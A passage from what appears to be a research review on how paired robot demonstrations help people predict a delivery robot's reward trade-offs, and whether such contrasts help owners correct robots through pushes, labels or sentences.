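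Other comments suggest that the similarity between scenes caused confusion. Participants could not rewatch earlier demonstrations, and some thought they had seen the robot behave differently in the same scene. One person wondered why the robot had quit in one layout and then done the job in the next "even though it was the same". Someone who misses the difference between two scenes may conclude that the robot is inconsistent, when the pair was supposed to reveal a consistent trade-off. This could happen with any minimal pair if viewers have to remember the first scene while watching the second.

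The researchers proposed showing the two scenes side by side and outlining the object that differs. In their example, the robot makes a delivery in one scene but quits in the other, where its path has one more mud patch. The pair would be easy to read, but it would not show how one mud patch compares with one step. Suppose the robot gains 26 points for a delivery, loses 3 per mud patch, and has to take ten steps. It would deliver the package with five patches on the route and quit with six. From this, the viewer would learn roughly how many steps and patches together are worth a delivery.

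People also found it hard to predict when the robot would quit. They had to find the best route and then decide whether it was worth taking, but most seemed to assume that the robot would do the job somehow. The researchers removed the option to quit from later studies and let participants rewatch demonstrations. Showing a short and a long detour side by side would avoid both problems, but neither study did this.

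### Showing viewers what they do not expect

For the 2022 study, Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people and analysed results from 212 of them. They kept the delivery and skateboard worlds, with some changes, and added a world with two kinds of tile that carried different penalties. Participants saw five or seven demonstrations per world.

The study tested whether demonstrations teach more when they defy the viewer's expectations. A program kept track of the weights that a viewer might still believe in, and chose each demonstration in four steps:

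1. Pick a sample of those weights.
2. For each set of weights in the sample, work out the route the viewer would expect in every available scene.
3. Choose the scene in which the robot's actual route would rule out the largest share of the remaining weights.
4. Remove the weights that this route rules out, and start again.

A viewer who has seen only a two-step detour round mud may think the mud penalty is enormous. The program would then favour a scene where the robot goes through mud, which sets an upper limit on the penalty. It can therefore select both scenes of a pair without anyone having designed the pair.

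The comparison groups saw demonstrations from the 2021 method, which does not account for the viewer's expectations. All four groups saw similar, simple scenes, because both methods select such scenes when several demonstrations are equally informative. The study therefore did not test whether similarity helps, which is unfortunate because participants could now go back and check how two scenes differed.

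People who saw the unexpected demonstrations got 83% of the easy tests right, compared with 90% for the others (p = 0.002). They did better on the hard tests, getting 44% right compared with 37% (p = 0.048). Overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). The people who saw the unexpected demonstrations also rated the lessons as more effortful and rewatched the demonstrations slightly more often.

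Half of the participants in each condition learned about the features a few at a time. The scores for the four groups show the source of the loss on easy tests.

| Demonstrations | Features | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | All from the start | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| 2021 method | A few at a time | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Unexpected | All from the start | 75% | 42% | 63% |
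| Unexpected | A few at a time | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Only one group did badly on easy tests. The program would have needed fewer demonstrations for this group than for the others, so in two of the worlds Lee and colleagues made it choose demonstrations that provided only about 70% of the maximum information. The low score may therefore be due to those particular demonstrations rather than surprise, so it is too early to conclude that surprising people makes them worse at easy predictions.

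As with similarity, the effects appeared only in the skateboard world. Lee found that the unexpected demonstrations there raised scores on hard tests from 27% to 49% and lowered scores on easy tests from 77% to 59%. These changes are large enough to account for nearly all of the average effects across the three worlds.

### Introducing features a few at a time

Variation theory recommends that learners study each aspect separately before several vary together. Lee and colleagues tried something similar with robot features. In the delivery world, for example, one version of the lesson began with scenes with a tradeoff between mud and steps, then showed tradeoffs between recharging and steps, and ended with scenes that involved all three.

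This order had no detectable effect on test scores (p = 0.18), mental effort (p = 0.14) or how informative people found the demonstrations (p = 0.81). The estimated benefit for test scores was about 0.2 standard deviations (95% interval roughly −0.1 to 0.45), so the study rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Lee and colleagues suggest that three features may have been too few for the order to matter. This fits the classroom results, where separating aspects helped more clearly when there were more of them. But if the lessons had been too easy, some benefit should still have appeared in the skateboard world, where people struggled most. Lee and colleagues looked for a difference between worlds and found none.

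Another possibility is that the two versions of the lesson were too similar. In every group, participants knew all the features in advance and the demonstrations provided the same total information. The ordinary lessons also favoured simple scenes and became more informative as they went on, so they may often have begun with only two features anyway. A stronger test would compare the gradual order with a lesson that mixed all the features from the first scene onward.

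The premise could also be wrong for adults learning about robots. If they already notice the features and struggle only to judge how much each one matters, the order of the features would help little.

Introducing features gradually may still help when the examples are demanding. Among people who saw unexpected demonstrations, those who met the features gradually got 91% of the easy tests right, compared with 75% for those who met them all at once. However, this difference may not be real, since it comes from one of several comparisons, and the lower-scoring group had the less informative demonstrations.

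The small contrast between the lessons seems the most likely explanation for the null result. Repeating the experiment with a robot that has six or more features would test both this explanation and the one about too few features, if the comparison lesson mixed the features thoroughly.

### Copying routes instead of inferring trade-offs

All these methods assume that viewers infer the robot's weights and then use them to plan a route. Viewers could instead recall the most similar scene they have seen and predict that the robot will do the same thing. This copying takes less calculation and works well as long as new scenes resemble old ones.

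Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied both strategies, copying and inferring rewards. In their simulations, a program that copied usually made better predictions from examples selected for copying, and a program that inferred rewards did better with examples selected for inference. They then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in either a grid world or an HIV treatment simulator. They expected inference to be harder in the simulator because people would not know how a drug changes a patient's condition. People used different strategies in different contexts, and in some cases they did better when the examples suited their strategy.

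Lee, Admoni and Simmons found signs of both strategies in their participants' comments. One person wrote about working out "what is worth it or not in the game", while another described memorising patterns and matching the best moves to them. Two people independently classified 47 comments. They counted 25 and 27 as inference, 7 and 9 as copying, and the rest as unclear. The comments were optional and came from only 27 of the 162 participants. The instructions had explained that the robot's score depended on weighted features, which may have encouraged people to infer the weights.

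One participant reasoned almost exactly as the theory assumes. They wrote an inequality for each of the five delivery demonstrations and solved them together. They concluded that if an ordinary step lost 1 point, a step into mud must lose at least 3 and a delivery must be worth at least 20. Both limits were correct, since a step into mud lost 4 points in total and a delivery was worth 26. But the participant then gave 3 and 20 as the answers. Even a careful viewer can mistake a limit for the value itself, which is one reason to show scenes on both sides of a tipping point.

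What people say about their reasoning may not match how they make predictions, however, and some of the test scores look more like copying.

In the second 2021 experiment, a third of participants saw only highly informative demonstrations. They got 46% of the hard tests right, compared with 34% for those whose demonstrations went from easy to hard (p = 0.05). They did slightly worse on easy and medium tests, though not significantly. Reversing the easy-to-hard order made almost no difference to scores on those tests. People who inferred the weights more precisely should do at least as well on easy tests, whereas people who copied would do best on tests that resembled the demonstrations, and informative demonstrations tend to resemble hard tests.

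Lee offers copying as one explanation for the 2022 results too, because people who saw unexpected demonstrations also did better on hard tests and worse on easy ones. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, suggest instead that the lessons moved on too quickly. They tested people along the way and gave extra help after mistakes, which reduced regret by 43% compared with a fixed sequence.

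The results from the group that was introduced to the features gradually are inconclusive. Its high score on easy tests could mean that a slower pace helped, or that its early scenes looked more like those tests.

Copying is a particular problem for minimal pairs, because the two scenes look alike but the robot behaves differently in them. Suppose a viewer has seen the delivery robot take a two-step detour round one mud patch but not a four-step one, and must now predict its route when a four-step detour would avoid three patches. A viewer who copies is likely to remember that the robot didn't take the earlier four-step detour, and predict that it will go through the mud. If the viewer has instead inferred that avoiding each patch is worth at least two steps, they can work out that avoiding three is worth at least six, and correctly predict the detour.

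A teacher could use this scene as a quick check after showing the pair. Anyone who answers incorrectly could then see a second pair with three patches in both scenes, where the robot takes an eight-step detour but not a ten-step one. Across the two pairs, the detour's length alone no longer predicts the robot's choice, so viewers have a reason to consider how much mud the detour avoids.

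## Whether people who see contrasts give robots better corrections

A viewer who passes that check can predict the robot's route, but an owner often wants to change it. The experiments with contrasting robot behaviours measured how well people predicted, identified or judged robots, not how well they corrected the robots. Narayan's participants corrected wrong routes, but only to learn about the robots, which did not change in response. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people pushed a robot arm, labelled text for a computer program, or guided an arm through the right motion.

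### Predicting a robot, stating its trade-off and correcting it

| Outcome | What the delivery robot's owner can do |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Say which route the robot will take in a new scene |
| Stating the trade-off | Say that the robot treats a mud patch as about as bad as three steps |
| Correction | Get the robot to accept detours of up to ten steps instead |

People can know a robot's trade-offs and still predict its behavior poorly. Lee gave some participants the exact weights, so they could have stated every trade-off, yet they predicted routes less accurately than people who had learned from demonstrations and practice. The reverse may also happen, since someone who copies the most similar scene they remember may predict well without being able to state any trade-off.

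Correcting a robot also means giving it an example that conveys what the owner wants. Suppose an owner has worked out from a pair of robot demonstrations that the robot treats crossing a mud patch as equivalent to walking between two and four extra steps. If they lead it round the mud when it is about to cross to save four steps, it can infer only that avoiding a patch is worth at least four steps, so it might still cross to save six. To teach it that the limit is between ten and twelve, the owner should lead it round when the detour adds ten steps and through the mud when the detour adds twelve. An owner could predict the robot perfectly without thinking to give both demonstrations, or give both without having watched the robot, although they might then waste effort on trade-offs it already makes correctly.

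To correct a robot while it works, an owner also has to notice in time that it is about to make a mistake. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and could push it whenever they thought it needed correcting. For some people, the arm exaggerated its motion to reveal its target early. For others, it took an efficient path or first headed towards the wrong targets.

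Revealing the target early did not significantly change how often people missed a necessary correction or made an unnecessary one. The robot's failure rate mattered more. People missed 11% of failures when the arm was set to fail three times in four, and 3% when it was set to fail one time in four. They interrupted 2% of successful attempts at the higher failure rate and 10% at the lower one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and step in at the first sign of trouble.

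These participants already knew which hole was right and missed few failures, so clearer motion could not have helped them much. The result is still a reason not to assume that people will correct a robot better when its behaviour is easier to read. A pair of demonstrations that makes a robot look unreliable might even lead people to overlook some of its later mistakes.

### Corrections that change more than the person intends

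Even an owner who knows exactly what to change may change something else by accident. Someone who pushes a robot's hand down to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup, and the robot could learn to carry cups at an angle. In 2018, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues tested a way to prevent this, and *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes the experiment in full.

After each push, their program estimates the trajectory the person intended and compares its features with those of the robot's planned trajectory. One version then adjusts the weight of every feature that changed, while the other adjusts only the weight of the feature that changed most.

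Twelve people tried both versions on an arm that was carrying a cup. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both the height and the angle were wrong, the one-feature version learned more accurate weights (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, the two versions were about equally accurate overall, but the one-feature version did better on the angle and worse on the height, which people were trying to correct. It made fewer adjustments in the wrong direction in both tasks, but did not significantly reduce the time people spent on corrections or the force they used.

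Booth and colleagues classify the one-feature version as a contrast and conclude that people are better at correcting a trajectory one feature at a time. But it was the program that isolated the feature. Bajcsy and colleagues told participants how each version learned but didn't ask them to correct one feature at a time. In simulations, the one-feature version had an advantage only when the simulated person's pushes were imprecise. That person had to intervene at an average of 3.56 time steps with the one-feature version and 5.24 with the other. The benefit came from filtering out accidental corrections, and seeing a pair of demonstrations would not make anyone's pushes more precise.

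Considering each push separately can also lose information. If someone lowers the cup, tilts it by accident and then straightens it, the last push makes sense only given the accidental tilt. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for missing such connections.

Before each task, every participant saw both the arm's original trajectory and the trajectory they should aim for, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing this contrast helps people give corrections. A researcher could test this by showing some people only the desired trajectory.

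### Making the difference easy to see

Labelling examples for a computer program is a simpler kind of correction, because the person only has to choose a label. Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, built a tool called Mocha that uses variation theory to choose what people label next. Suppose someone has labelled the review "Breakfast was delicious" as being about the product, and the program has learned to apply that label to any review containing "delicious" or "good". Mocha might then show them "Breakfast was good but overpriced", which fits the program's rule but is also about price.

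Eighteen people used three versions of the tool for 25 minutes each.

| Version | Average number of examples labelled |
|---|---|
| Counterexamples made without variation theory | 70.8 |
| Counterexamples made with variation theory | 69.7 |
| The same, with unchanged words in grey and changed words in black | 84.6 |

With the highlighting, people labelled each batch of counterexamples significantly faster and felt they learned more about the data. Without it, they labelled the variation-theory counterexamples no faster than the others.

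The programs also did better with the labelled counterexamples. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of their labels that were right with the share of the right labels they found, was 0.52 without the counterexamples and 0.72 with them. Scores rose for 16 of the 18 people's programs. But Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not compare the programs' scores across the three versions of the tool, so the improvement may come from the extra training data rather than the theory behind it.

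The study suggests that a well-chosen difference between paired demonstrations may help little if viewers have trouble finding it. A designer could fade everything that matches in the two scenes and outline the wall that lengthens the detour. It is unclear whether this would improve corrections, because people who label faster do not necessarily label better, and moving a robot takes more skill than choosing a label.

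### Telling people which feature to correct

Merker and colleagues came closest to answering this question. Their participants corrected a robot arm carrying a mug after getting no guidance, watching one trajectory, or getting a sentence such as "I am uncertain how to handle" the distance to the laptop. Participants knew all four aims of the task in advance, and they gave three demonstrations for each of two faults in each condition.

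The learned reward improved only after people received the sentence, and only when the learning algorithm assumed that they had concentrated on the named feature. Without that assumption, the reward got slightly worse even after the sentence. The sentence therefore seems to have helped mainly by justifying the assumption, rather than by improving how people moved the arm. A pair could also justify the assumption, because the designer knows which trade-off the pair shows. A fair comparison would have to use the same assumption for both the pair and the sentence.

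The sentence did change how people moved the arm. When it mentioned the distance to a person, participants kept the mug about as far away on average as they did without guidance, but their distances varied more than four times as much (a standard deviation of 0.099, compared with 0.022). Some thought they were being asked to show a safe working distance, and others thought they should stay as far away as possible.

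Merker and colleagues suggest adding visualizations of the intended behaviour. A pair of the robot's own trajectories would instead show its current behaviour, such as how close the arm goes to a person to stay away from a laptop. The owner could then decide whether that is too close.

The experiment did not include such a pair. Participants who watched the arm saw a single trajectory, which they could compare only with the one they had in mind. Five of the twelve still preferred this kind of guidance, as many as preferred the sentence. One of them found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". But a small correction can teach the robot too little. When the owner leads the delivery robot on a four-step detour, for example, it learns nothing about longer ones.

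### A sentence, a pair or both

The sentence in that experiment named a feature but not a trade-off. The delivery robot could instead display "I will take two extra steps to avoid a mud patch, but not four," which contains everything a perfect reasoner would learn from the single-patch pair. If the owner could reply "make that ten", nobody would need a demonstration. For a robot this simple, a sentence is probably the better tool for correction, though perhaps not for prediction.

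Correcting the robot with a sentence works less well when the features have no familiar units or the owner has no number in mind. Few people could say how many centimetres closer to a person they would let a mug of coffee pass to keep it ten centimetres further from a laptop, but they may still recognise a trajectory that goes too close. A pair of trajectories gives them two concrete options to judge, and the one they object to shows which way the weights should change.

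Words and demonstrations can also work together. Lee and colleagues named the features in words and left participants to infer the weights from demonstrations. Stating the trade-off afterwards would fit the classroom evidence, in which comparing cases helped most when learners received the principle after the comparison. But those studies measured understanding, and a person about to correct a robot more immediately needs to know which feature is wrong. Merker and colleagues' participants often chose the wrong feature after watching the arm, and people comparing two arm motions could make the same mistake because many joints move at once. A reasonable compromise is to name the features first, then show the pair, and state the trade-off last.

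Lee's results give some reason to doubt that the last step would add much, since adding the exact weights to demonstrations barely improved people's predictions. But the weights were visible throughout, so the study did not test whether showing them at the end would have helped more.

An experiment on this question would need at least four groups: one that sees only the pair, one that reads only the sentence, and two that get both in opposite orders. Everyone would then correct the same faulty robot, and the researchers would measure its regret in new scenes under the reward function participants were trying to teach. Before correcting the robot, participants should also predict its routes and state its trade-off, so that the researchers can test whether people who do well at those tasks also give better corrections.

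### When a pair hides the real mistake

A pair directs attention to the trade-off the designer chose, which may not be the one the robot got wrong. Suppose the designer shows how the delivery robot trades mud against steps, but its packages arrive late because it goes too far out of its way to recharge. People cannot see this fault in a minimal pair, because the designer has removed the recharge station to isolate the trade-off between mud and steps.

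Both recent studies suggest that guiding attention has this disadvantage. Mocha's users generally skipped the grey text when they read the examples aloud. In Merker and colleagues' experiment, people became less consistent about the features that the sentence did not name. For example, when the sentence named the distance to a person, the standard deviation of their distances to the laptop was 3.4 times as large as without guidance.

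Merker and colleagues' algorithm allows for this by giving little weight to how people handled the unnamed features in those demonstrations. That weighting makes sense if the sentence names the real fault, as it always did in their experiment with people. If it names the wrong one, the algorithm will largely ignore the corrections the robot most needs, and the same would happen with a badly chosen pair.

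One way to reduce the risk is to choose the pair based on the robot's uncertainty. Merker and colleagues' program measures how much each feature varied across the original demonstrations, and treats wide variation as a sign that people were not attending to that feature. In simulations, demonstrations that targeted the features it selected generally improved the reward more than those that targeted random features. But the program will treat a feature that hardly varied as settled, even if the training scenes never allowed it to vary.

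Uncertainty also can't guide the program to something the robot cannot represent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that methods for tracking uncertainty compare the robot's hypotheses but don't test whether any of them is correct. If the reward function has no feature for noise, the program will never select a pair about noise, even if the robot's noise disturbs its owner.

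The owner should therefore watch the robot in several ordinary scenes and say what looks wrong before anyone chooses a pair. The designer can then build pairs around both those complaints and the robot's uncertainty. Owners will sometimes blame the wrong feature, but a pair can help them discover the mistake. If they blame the mud penalty for late deliveries, and the pair shows the robot trading off mud and delay as they would want, they will know to look for the fault elsewhere.
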